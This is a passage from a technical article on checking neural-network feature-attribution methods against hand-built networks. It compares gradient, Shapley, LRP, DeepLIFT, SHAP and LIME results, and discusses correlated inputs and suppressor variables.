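In a deeper network, the designer computes each unit's highest value in the same way, with max in place of min, and uses the lowest and highest values as the range for the next layer. These bounds are safe but sometimes wider than necessary. Suppose two units both hold x + 2, which lies between 1 and 3, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculation treats the units as independent and returns a range from −2 to 2. A designer who relies on this range adds a larger bias than necessary, which does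 no harm to the function.

Very large biases cause rounding errors, because computers store a limited number of digits. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart. If the biases were one million instead of 2, an input of x₁ = 0.1 would become 1,000,000.125 in the hidden unit. Ablation would then give x₁ 0.25, while gradient × input would still give 0.2, the value both methods give in exact arithmetic.

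### Reading the output before the softmax

Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns one score per class, called a *logit*, into probabilities that add up to 1. Sarpong and Commey define attribution for classifiers on the score. Attributions for a hand-set network must also be defined on the score, because the softmax makes the output nonlinear and makes the features interact.

Suppose the offset design supplies the score for one class and the score for a second class is always 0. The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), which is 0.5 at the reference and 0.953 at (1, −1, 0.5). The definitions now disagree about this probability:

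| Definition | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.136 |
| Ablation | 0.222 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.293 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.302 | 0.151 | 0 | 0.453 |
| Shapley value | 0.301 | 0.151 | 0 | 0.453 |

(Sums are rounded separately.) The softmax has nearly levelled off at a score of 3, so gradient × input accounts for less than a third of the 0.453 change. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value still differ by less than 0.001, which a tester who looked only at these two methods could easily mistake for rounding error.

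Software may also treat scores and probabilities differently. Lee and colleagues built a hand-set classifier in which some features raise every class's score by the same amount. Such equal additions don't change the softmax output, so these features have no effect on the probabilities. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the PyTorch library Captum, still gave them large attributions, with a mean square of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalising step that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend for scores but Captum applied to probabilities. When they attributed the scores instead, the error was zero with normalising and 0.991 without it. The second error isn't evidence of a bug, because the features do raise each score, and the correct attribution depends on whether the test is about scores or probabilities.

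### Decoys that can catch something

The correct attribution for a decoy is always zero. Sundararajan and colleagues made this an axiom for any variable that a function doesn't depend on. A decoy at its reference value is a weak test, because any method that multiplies by the distance from the reference automatically returns zero. This is why x₃ is 0.5 in the example. The decoy's hidden unit should also be active, so that the test can detect methods that give credit to active units even when they don't affect the output.

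Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do credit decoys, as Sarpong and Commey point out. LRP has several rules for dividing a unit's share of the output, called its *relevance*, among the units or inputs that feed it. One of these, the "flat" rule, treats all of a layer's weights as ones, according to the documentation of Zennit, a Python library for LRP. In the paired design, ordinary LRP passes a relevance of 2 to ReLU(x₁) and 1 to ReLU(−x₂). If the flat rule is then applied at the first layer, it divides each of these equally among all three inputs, including those whose connections have weight zero. The result is (1, 1, 1), so the decoy gets as much credit as x₁. The program has applied the flat rule correctly, but that rule measures something different from the four definitions.

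### One path per feature

The four definitions depend only on the function a network computes. Other methods also depend on how it computes it. To see the difference, take a network that passes on a positive number x by two routes:

y = 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x)

For x > 0 this equals x. At x = 1 with reference 0, the slope is 3 − 2 = 1, ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0, and integrated gradients and the Shapley value also give 1.

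*Guided backpropagation* gives 3. It is a modified gradient that *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced for visualising what image networks respond to. An ordinary gradient is computed backwards from the output, and at each open ReLU the signal passes through unchanged, while a closed ReLU stops it. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out the rules side by side. If R is the signal that arrives at a ReLU from above and z is the unit's total, the signal that continues downwards is

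- R if z > 0, otherwise 0, for the ordinary gradient;
- max(0, R), whatever z is, for an older method called Deconvnet;
- max(0, R) if z > 0, otherwise 0, for guided backpropagation.

In the two-path network, the signals arriving at the two units are 3 and −2. Guided backpropagation keeps the 3 and discards the −2. The designer can make the error arbitrarily large, since 100·ReLU(x) − 99·ReLU(x) is the same function and guided backpropagation gives 100.

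Removing hidden units also gives results that depend on the wiring. At x = 1, setting the first unit to zero lowers the output by 3, from 1 to −2, while setting the second to zero raises it by 2, from 1 to 3. Both numbers correctly describe the units, but neither is the contribution of x.

Ancona and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over all paths from an input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and its units' slopes. Networks that compute the same function have the same total, but the individual terms can differ, so a method that changes terms before adding them can give different answers for identical functions. If each feature has only one *active path* (a chain of non-zero weights and open units), the sum has only one non-zero term, and the total can't be redistributed among several. The paired design meets this condition even though it has two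 units per feature, because one of the two is always closed.

Guided backpropagation and Deconvnet can fail even when each feature has only one path, because they discard negative signals. In the offset design, the signal reaching the unit of x₂ is −1, so both methods drop it. Multiplied by the inputs, their results are (2, 0, 0), which makes x₂ look like a decoy. Shrikumar and colleagues warned that both methods can miss inputs that contribute negatively to the output, but here they miss one that contributes positively. x₂ has a negative weight and a negative value, so it adds 1 to the output.

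On the paired design, both methods give the correct (2, 1, 0) at the same input. The open unit for x₂ is ReLU(−x₂), whose output weight is +1, so both methods keep its signal. At (1, 1, 0.5), where the correct answer is (2, −1, 0), the open unit is ReLU(x₂) with output weight −1, and guided backpropagation gives (2, 0, 0). Deconvnet still gives the correct answer, but only by coincidence. Its backward rule does not depend on whether units are open, and it gets the slope of −1 from ReLU(−x₂), which is closed. A tester who used only the paired design would conclude that Deconvnet computes attributions correctly. The offset design shows that this is wrong at the first input. It is therefore worth running both designs, at inputs with positive and negative contributions.

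### How biases enter LRP and DeepLIFT

The offset design has four biases, and LRP and DeepLIFT treat them differently. The basic LRP rule gives each incoming unit a share of a unit's relevance in proportion to what it contributed to that unit's total:

share = (weight × incoming value) / (total, including the bias)

The version called ε-LRP adds a very small number ε to the denominator to avoid division by zero. DeepLIFT works with changes since the reference instead of the values themselves. Ancona and colleagues showed that both methods amount to a gradient in which some other ratio replaces the slope of each hidden unit. If σ is the unit's function, z its total at the input and z̄ its total at the reference, the ratios are:

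| Method | Ratio in place of the slope | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| ε-LRP (Proposition 1) | σ(z)/z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule (Proposition 2) | (σ(z) − σ(z̄))/(z − z̄) | xᵢ − rᵢ |

For a ReLU, σ(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is open and 0 when it is closed. This gives the first part of Proposition 3, that ε-LRP equals gradient × input with a zero reference on a network whose only non-linear units are ReLUs. The second part is that ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no biases and σ(0) = 0, because every z̄ is then zero and the two ratios are the same.

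The paired design satisfies both parts. The offset design has biases, so the second part doesn't apply, but the methods still agree because its units are open at both the input and the reference, which makes both ratios equal 1.

On the offset design, ε-LRP gives attributions of (2, 1, 0). The output of 3 is the sum of 6 from h₁, −1 from h₂ and −2 from the output bias, so h₁ receives a relevance of 6 and h₂ receives −1. The total of h₁ is 3, with 1 from x₁ and 2 from the bias, so x₁ receives a third of the 6, which is 2, and the bias absorbs the other 4. The total of h₂ is 1, with −1 from x₂ and 2 from the bias, so x₂ receives −1 times −1, which is 1, and the bias absorbs −2.

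Sarpong and Commey state that ε-LRP equals gradient × input only on ReLU networks without biases. The calculation shows that this is too strict for the rule Ancona and colleagues analysed, as long as the biases stay in the denominators. (Anyone coding the rule from the main text of their paper should note that the formula there places the bias inside the sum over incoming units, which would add it once for each of them. The proof in the appendix adds it only once.)

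In total, the biases absorb −2 + 4 − 2 = 0, which is the output at the zero reference. If the designer adds 5 to the output bias, the output becomes 8, the features still get (2, 1, 0), and the biases absorb 5. This correctly explains the change from the reference, but LRP's users often want the input relevances to add up to the whole output, a property called *conservation*. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes conservation as exact except for what the biases and the stabilising ε absorb. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) suggests training the model with its biases fixed at zero.

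If a network already has biases, leaving them out of the denominators restores conservation. In the offset design, h₁ and h₂ then contribute 6 and −1 to a total of 5. Of the output of 3, h₁ gets 6/5, or 3.6, and h₂ gets −1/5, or −0.6. Each hidden unit has only one active input, which receives that unit's full attribution, so the input attributions are (3.6, −0.6, 0). The credit for x₁ is 80% too high, and the credit for x₂ has the wrong sign. The attributions still sum to 3, so a completeness test would not detect these errors.

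These numbers also depend on the offset, which does not affect the function. With an offset of 10 instead of 2, the variant gives about 5.08 and −2.08. As the offset grows, the values approach 6 and −3.

DeepLIFT avoids the problem because, as Koenen and Wright note, subtracting a unit's reference value from its actual value cancels the bias. Between the reference and the input, h₁ rises from 2 to 3 and h₂ falls from 2 to 1. Multiplying these changes by the output weights gives 2 and 1.

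The results for both designs at (1, −1, 0.5), with a zero reference, are:

| Method | Offset design | Paired design |
|---|---|---|
| All four definitions | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| ε-LRP, biases in the denominators | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| LRP, biases left out | (3.6, −0.6, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation × input | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
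| Deconvnet × input | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |

Whether a program leaves out the biases can depend on a setting. Zennit's LRP rules accept a list of parameters to set to zero, which is empty by default, and a helper function adds the bias to it. In Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, for a similar Julia library, one rule keeps the bias in the denominator and the flat rule sets it to zero. A test report should therefore name the rule and the treatment of biases, since "LRP" alone doesn't determine the result.

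Biases also caused the largest discrepancy that Koenen and Wright traced with a hand-set network. In their comparison of packages, innsight and the Python package innvestigate gave different results for LRP's α-β rule only when the network had biases. The rule weights positive and negative contributions separately. They built a network with one input, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, which outputs 0.75 at x = 1. With α = 1, innsight gave 0.75 and innvestigate gave 1. They concluded that innvestigate probably counted the negative bias among the positive contributions.

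With a zero reference, all four definitions give 1 for this network, because the output rises from −0.25 to 0.75. Of the two packages, only the one that departed from the formula matched this ground truth. With α = 2, the packages gave 1.5 and 2, both wrong. A tester can use an agreement network to check whether a program returns the common answer of the four definitions. If the method was never meant to return that answer, the tester must also work out the method's own formula by hand for the same network.

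### Why DeepLIFT needs separate paths

DeepLIFT gets both designs right, but it can fail on a network that computes an equally simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that have the same output for every input:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both networks output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). In A, the last unit's total input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT uses a ratio of 1/2 and gives (1.5, −0.5). In B, DeepLIFT applies a ratio earlier, at the unit ReLU(x₁ − 1). That unit's total input rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 2/3 and DeepLIFT gives (2, −1).

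Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to show that DeepLIFT lacks *implementation invariance*, meaning that it can give different attributions for equal functions. Sarpong and Commey's comparison of methods lists DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as having this property, but the example shows that it does not. Sundararajan and colleagues also report that LRP gives different results for the two networks. This is true of the variant that leaves biases out of the denominators, which gives the same two pairs of numbers as DeepLIFT. With the biases included, ε-LRP equals gradient × input and gives (3, −1) for both networks.

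On A and B themselves, the four definitions disagree, because the last unit of A and the first unit of B are closed at the reference. But subtracting one network from the other produces a function on which they must agree:

y = ReLU(x₁) + A − B

A and B cancel, so for positive x₁ this network outputs x₁, and x₂ is a decoy. At (3, 1), all four definitions give (3, 0). DeepLIFT assigns 3 + 1.5 − 2 = 2.5 to x₁ and −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 to x₂. The decoy receives a sixth of the credit, although the total is still correct.

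This cannot happen in the offset or paired design, because no hidden unit there depends on more than one feature. DeepLIFT's attributions add up to the change in output, both for the whole network and for each feature's separate part of it. Each part contains only one feature, so that feature's attribution equals the change it caused.

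## Independent inputs and a shared reference value

The attributions calculated so far needed a network, an input and a reference value, but no data. When the reference value is fixed, correlations between features don't affect the attributions, because the network's output at a point doesn't depend on how often that point occurs.

Much Shapley software needs data. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's popular explanation tool, replaces an absent feature with values from a data set and averages the resulting outputs. Its attributions add up to the difference between the output for one case and the average output. Anyone who compares SHAP with the other definitions therefore has to account for correlations in the data and for the reference value each method uses.

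### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

There are two common ways to fill in an absent feature. The *marginal* version draws it from its overall distribution and ignores the features that are known. The *conditional* version draws it only from cases that match the known features. In formulas, with S for the known features and R for the rest:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

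E stands for an average over the data, small letters for the actual values and capitals for values drawn from the data. The marginal version is also called interventional, and the conditional version observational. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that uses a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. If the age is known to be 12 and the licence feature is left out, the marginal version draws licence values from the whole population, so some of the model's inputs are 12-year-olds with licences. The conditional version draws only from 12-year-olds, none of whom has a licence.

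For a linear model, f(x) = c + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the marginal version is easy to work out. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so an absent feature contributes its weight times its mean. When feature i joins, its term changes from wᵢE[Xᵢ] to wᵢxᵢ and no other term moves, so its Shapley value is

wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

This is Lundberg and Lee's formula for independent features, called Linear SHAP. For a linear model, the marginal version uses only the feature means, so the formula holds however the features are correlated.

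In the conditional version, an absent feature j contributes wⱼ times its expected value given the features known so far. Learning xᵢ can therefore change the terms of features that are still absent. If the features are independent, learning xᵢ leaves those expected values at E[Xⱼ], so the conditional version also gives wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]).

Averaging over data also makes the straight-line condition stricter. If a feature enters through a curve gᵢ, the marginal version gives it gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)], while a fixed reference at the mean gives it gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(E[Xᵢ]). For example, if gᵢ(xᵢ) = xᵢ² and Xᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1, then at xᵢ = 0 the fixed reference gives 0, but the marginal version gives −1 because the average of Xᵢ² over the data is 1.

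The offset design from the previous section has this problem if the data leave its permitted range. Its unit for x₁ outputs zero when x₁ is below −2, as about 2.3% of values from a standard normal distribution are. The unit's average output is then about 2.008 instead of 2, and SHAP gives x₁ = 1 an attribution of 1.983 instead of 2. The paired design has no such limit and gives exactly 2.

### Measuring from zero or from the mean

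Even with independent inputs and a linear network, two correct attribution programs can disagree if they use different reference values. Ablating feature i to zero gives wᵢxᵢ, while SHAP uses the feature's mean as the reference and gives wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]). The results differ by wᵢE[Xᵢ], which is zero only if the feature's weight or mean is zero.

The gap can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Take the function f = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃ again, at (1, −1, 0.5), and suppose the features have means of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5:

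| Measured from | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The means | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.9 |

With zero as the reference, x₁ gets twice as much attribution as x₂. With the means as the reference, x₂ gets almost four times as much as x₁, because x₁'s value of 1 is close to its mean and x₂'s value of −1 is far from its mean. Both rows are correct, and each sums to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference. The output is 3 at the input, 0 at zero and 1.1 at the means, so the sums are 3 and 1.9.

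The simplest remedy is to give SHAP a data set whose only row is the chosen reference. Sarpong and Commey describe the fixed-reference Shapley value as this limiting case of the marginal version. The alternative is to keep the data and set every other method's reference to the feature means, which works for linear networks but not for nonlinear ones. Some tests of explainers instead subtract the mean from each true contribution before scoring. AttributionLab includes an experiment with a deliberately wrong reference.

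Lundberg and Lee's paper contains a slip that affects completeness checks. Its statement of Linear SHAP gives the starting value, to which the attributions are added, as the model's constant c. This is correct only when the weighted input means sum to zero. The starting value should be the average output, which is 1.1 in the example. Adding the attributions' total of 1.9 then gives the model's output of 3, whereas starting from c, which is 0, gives only 1.9.

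### Credit for an input that the network never reads

With correlated inputs, the two Shapley versions part ways even on the simplest possible network. Let f = x₁, so that x₂ is a decoy. Let both inputs be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. For such inputs, the expected value of X₁ given X₂ = x₂ is 0.8x₂. At the input (1, 1), the values of v(S) are:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
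|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal version gives (1, 0), since x₂ never changes the output. In the conditional version, x₂ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.4. x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so it gets 0.6. The conditional version therefore gives 40% of the credit to an input that the network ignores.

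At (1, −1), knowing x₂ suggests that x₁ is negative. The conditional version gives (1.4, −0.4), which attributes more than the entire output to x₁.

Rozenfeld gives the general formula for two inputs of this kind with weights w₁ and w₂ and correlation ρ:

φ₁ = w₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂)

φ₂ = w₂x₂ − (ρ/2)(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂)

The correlation moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. If w₂x₁ = w₁x₂, no credit moves. For the plain sum x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), both versions give (1, 1) at every correlation, so a test at that input can't show which one a program computes. Sarpong and Commey's statement that the two versions yield different Shapley values whenever features are dependent therefore doesn't hold at every input. For f = 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, −1), a correlation of 0.8 does move credit, from (2, 1) to (2.4, 0.6).

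*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an even starker example, in which two binary inputs are always equal and the model again outputs x₁. The conditional version splits the credit evenly, because either input reveals the other. Although f ignores x₂, giving it credit is consistent with the axiom that useless players get nothing, because Shapley's axioms apply to the game v(S), and x₂ does change the payoff in the conditional game.

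### Describing the model or describing the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version and used the marginal version as an easier-to-compute approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal version should be the definition. In their view, an explanation of an algorithm should describe how the output changes when someone sets an input to a given value. They distinguish the real feature, such as a person's age, from the number entered into the program. Changing the number doesn't change anything else about the person, so the remaining inputs should keep their usual distribution, as they do in the marginal version.

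Rozenfeld also points out that, for two features, the conditional version equals the average of two causal accounts, one in which x₁ influences x₂ and one in which x₂ influences x₁. Nothing in the data supports either influence, so Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation.

The main objection to the marginal version is that it evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs, such as the 12-year-old driver. A network was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be meaningless. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that labels pictures with many black pixels as "dog". If the method removes pixels by blacking them out, that quirk can dominate the explanation of a real dog picture. A dishonest developer can also change a biased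 model only on inputs that never occur, so that its explanations look unbiased while its predictions stay biased.

The obvious way to compute the conditional version is to average over the rows of the data set that match the known features. But with continuous measurements, usually no two rows share a value, so a single known feature already picks out one row. Whichever feature comes first then gets the entire change in output, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Yeh and colleagues show that manipulation at rare inputs can also affect the conditional version, and they propose a compromise that accounts for both the model and the density of the data.

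Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) held that neither side is right in general, and the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, has become the usual name for the choice. They tested each version where they expected it to do well:

- For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, reset up to ten of them to the average in that order, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The marginal ranking lowered the odds much faster.
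- For genes, they took real measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

The loan result was close to guaranteed because the log odds of a logistic regression are linear in the features, so resetting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly its marginal Shapley value. The gene result is more informative, but Chen and colleagues did about as well with marginal values when they replaced the Lasso with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. If the aim is to learn about the data, changing the model may work as well as changing the explanation.

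They also found a possible use for crediting inputs that are absent from a model. Their model predicted death within five years using age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The conditional version still credited body mass index because it correlates with the other features. The same effect could reveal that a lender's model relies on stand-ins for a characteristic it officially excludes, although they note that a plain correlation analysis can find these too.

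The field hasn't settled on either the conditional or the marginal version of Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional version has become standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP variant for decision trees, use the marginal version by default.

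The choice is easier for a hand-set agreement network. Impossible inputs are a concern because training leaves the network's behavior on them undefined, but here the designer has fixed the same weighted sum for every combination of inputs in the permitted range. The marginal version agrees with the other definitions even when the inputs are correlated, as long as the data stay in that range and the reference is shared. The conditional version is guaranteed to agree with them only if the inputs are independent.

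A program meant to compute conditional values must be checked against different reference values. For Gaussian inputs and a linear network, the formula above gives them. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces a library of artificial data sets with known distributions and adjustable correlations, so a tester can compute the conditional averages exactly. The library supports both versions.

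### Suppressor variables

Stefan Haufe and colleagues raise a more radical objection, which applies even when every method agrees. It concerns *suppressor variables*, inputs that carry no information about the target themselves but help a model remove irrelevant variation from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model subtracts the part that age explains. The model therefore gives age a weight, although age has no connection with the disease.

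The smallest example comes from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023). The target z is either 1 or −1. The first input is the target plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. A linear model with weights 1 and −1 recovers the target perfectly:

f = x₁ − x₂ = z

When z = 1 and η = −1, the input is (0, −1). With a zero reference, all four definitions give (0, 1), which attributes the whole output to the noise measurement x₂, even though x₂ alone cannot predict z. The marginal Shapley value is the same because both inputs have a mean of zero. The conditional Shapley value is (0.5, 0.5), because x₁ = 0 is equally likely with either target, so neither input value helps predict z until the other is known.

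Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version of this problem and found that most popular methods assign importance to the suppressor. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. Haufe and colleagues trace part of this result to a 2018 paper by Kindermans and coauthors, which showed that gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to the weights when the model is linear.

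*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) turned the objection into a definition, under which a feature is important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. Haufe and colleagues say a method has the *statistical association property* if every feature it marks as important meets this condition. They argue that most uses of attribution assume this property without stating it. A doctor who sees age highlighted will think age is a risk factor. An auditor who finds that a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute will suspect discrimination, when the model may be using the attribute to remove its influence from another input, as in the small example, where the output is free of η.

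The usual reply is that an attribution should be faithful to the model, and this model uses x₂. Without x₂, the model's squared error rises from zero to the variance of the noise. Haufe and colleagues answer that this only shows that tests based on deletion share the flaw of the methods they evaluate. But they concede that a developer may want to know which inputs a model uses, for example to prune the others, and that no single explanation can serve both this aim and theirs.

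The two sides are asking about different changes. If the noise changes in the world, both inputs move together and the output stays the same. If someone edits only the number fed in as x₂, the output changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Janzing and colleagues' distinction between real features and program inputs applies here too. Attribution to the network's inputs concerns the edited number, so x₂ deserves its credit, while what one can learn about z from x₂ is a question about the world.

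Wilming and colleagues also describe a method that answers the second question, which Haufe and coauthors proposed in 2014. Called *Pattern*, it scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, so it needs data as well as weights. It gives one list for the whole data set instead of one per case. Here it is beside the other methods on the two small networks:

| Method | f = x₁ at (1, 1), x₂ unread, correlation 0.8 | f = x₁ − x₂ at (0, −1), x₂ a suppressor |
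|---|---|---|
| Four definitions, zero reference | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Marginal Shapley | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Conditional Shapley | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Pattern | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) |

Pattern assigns 0 to the input that the second network depends on and 0.8 to the input that the first network doesn't use. Both scores describe association correctly but are wrong as descriptions of the network. Conditional Shapley values, which Chen and colleagues recommend for learning about the data, don't meet Haufe and colleagues' requirement either.

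Most of this conflict disappears when the inputs are independent. The covariance of input j with a linear output is then wⱼ times the variance of that input, which is zero exactly when the weight is zero, so both sides agree on which inputs deserve no credit. The weights 1 and −1 alone don't make x₂ a suppressor, since with independent inputs the same network subtracts one useful quantity from another. A hand-set network therefore has no suppressors until its designer adds correlated data and a target.

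### XAI-TRIS and its successors

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes XAI-TRIS, a benchmark that applies the suppressor question to trained image classifiers. Each image contains a tetromino, a four-square Tetris shape, mixed with background noise. In the linear task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. In a harder task, both shapes always appear, and the class depends on how their signs combine. In another, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. The correct attribution is the set of pixels that belong to the shapes.

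For suppressors, the relevant comparison is between images with independent noise in each pixel and images whose noise the designers smoothed, so that neighbouring pixels have similar noise. In the smoothed images, a background pixel next to the shape carries information about the noise on top of the shape. A classifier can use that pixel to subtract some of the noise, just as the linear model subtracts x₂.

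The designers trained linear models, fully connected networks and convolutional networks on 40,000 images per task, at noise levels that gave an average accuracy of at least 80%. They ran 16 attribution methods on correctly classified test images. One score was the share of total attribution that fell on the shapes, so any attribution to the background lowered it. For comparison, they scored four maps that don't depend on the classifier, including two from edge detectors and one of random noise.

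Smoothing the noise lowered the scores in most settings, as expected from the suppressor argument. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector scored higher than nearly all the attribution methods on the moving-shape and combined-sign tasks. No method was best in every setting. Kindermans and coauthors had developed PatternNet and PatternAttribution partly to deal with suppressors. These two methods did well on the linear task and best of all on combined signs, where both shapes are always in the same place, but they did worse when the shapes moved.

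These scores measure association with the class, so they aren't error rates for attribution to the network. If a classifier subtracts background pixels, a method that highlights them describes the classifier correctly but scores lower. A classifier may also rely on only part of a shape, as the designers acknowledge. They know how the images were generated, but the weights came from training, so the benchmark can't distinguish a method that credits pixels the network doesn't use from one that correctly highlights a suppressor. The edge detector's success is harder to dismiss, though it partly reflects how clearly the shapes stood out when they moved. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues cite a later controlled study in which methods favoured visually striking image features, including some absent from the training data.

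Since 2025, the group has moved from diagnosing problems to fixing them. Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal, which extends Pattern to nonlinear models. It starts with a linear approximation of the model near one input, such as the gradient or the output of LIME. It then uses the training data around that input to measure how each feature varies with the approximation's output, and reports this instead of the approximation's weights. They use the approximation's output rather than the true label because the label would "explain the task, not the model".

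The example for PatternLocal has three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The class depends on the sign of s₁s₂, and x₃ is a suppressor. The ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Its slopes with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1 they are 1, 2 and 1, so the suppressor gets as large a slope as x₁. The covariance of x₃ with the linear approximation is the variance of d times (1 − 2 + 1), which is zero, so PatternLocal drops the suppressor.

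That cancellation is exact only if all the data count equally. The paper is wrong to say that it holds for any weighting that favours nearby points evenly in all directions. If s₁, s₂ and d are Gaussian with variance 1 and the weighting is a Gaussian of width 1, the three scores are in the ratio 0.58 to 0.92 to 0.17. With a very narrow weighting, they return to the proportions of the slopes. The scores reflect the correlations only if the weighting is wide enough, but widening it makes the explanation less local.

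After Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the settings of every method they compared, PatternLocal gave less credit to irrelevant pixels than the others did on XAI-TRIS and on brain scans with artificial lesions. It would fail an agreement test with correlated inputs because it is designed to withhold credit from some inputs that the network uses.

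## How standard explainers score on additive models

An additive model has an exact ground truth even when it is trained rather than set by hand, because you can read off what each feature contributed. Linear regression is the simplest example. Two benchmarks from 2023 ran popular explainers on additive models, and both reported many failures. This is surprising, because ablation, integrated gradients and the Shapley value always agree on an additive function if they share a reference value. Much of the failure came from how the benchmarks compared the numbers.

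### LIME and KernelSHAP

Both benchmarks tested black-box explainers, which choose inputs, run the model and look only at the outputs. The two best known, LIME and KernelSHAP, fit a linear formula to those outputs.

LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses that linear model's coefficients as the attribution.

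KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that works for any model. It computes v(S), the output with only the features in S present, for many sets S, and fits the formula

v(S) ≈ φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, over all i in S

KernelSHAP gives a set of s out of n features the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one or three get a weight of 1/4 and pairs get 1/8. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the formula must match the model exactly on those two sets. When the formula is fitted to all 2ⁿ sets, the φᵢ are the Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey describe KernelSHAP as a special case of LIME's regression and note that other weights give other attributions.

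On an additive function, KernelSHAP's weights don't affect the result. Because v(S) is exactly a constant plus one number for each feature in S, the formula fits without error, and KernelSHAP finds the right numbers from any sample of sets large enough to determine them. R-bloggers' *SHAP Values of Additive Models* reports that SHAP algorithms typically give identical results on additive models, with slight differences if they sample or estimate a different baseline. Of these two causes, only the baseline should affect KernelSHAP.

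A regression penalty can still distort the result, because it pulls coefficients towards zero, and an L1 penalty sets small ones to exactly zero. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) switches this penalty off for KernelSHAP so that every feature gets a least-squares estimate.

### LIME with bins

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what LIME's default version for tables of numbers computes. LIME first divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data. To make a copy, it picks a random bin for each feature and then a random value inside that bin. The linear model's only inputs are indicators of whether each feature is in the same bin as in the original input. A copy's weight falls exponentially with the number of features outside their original bins.

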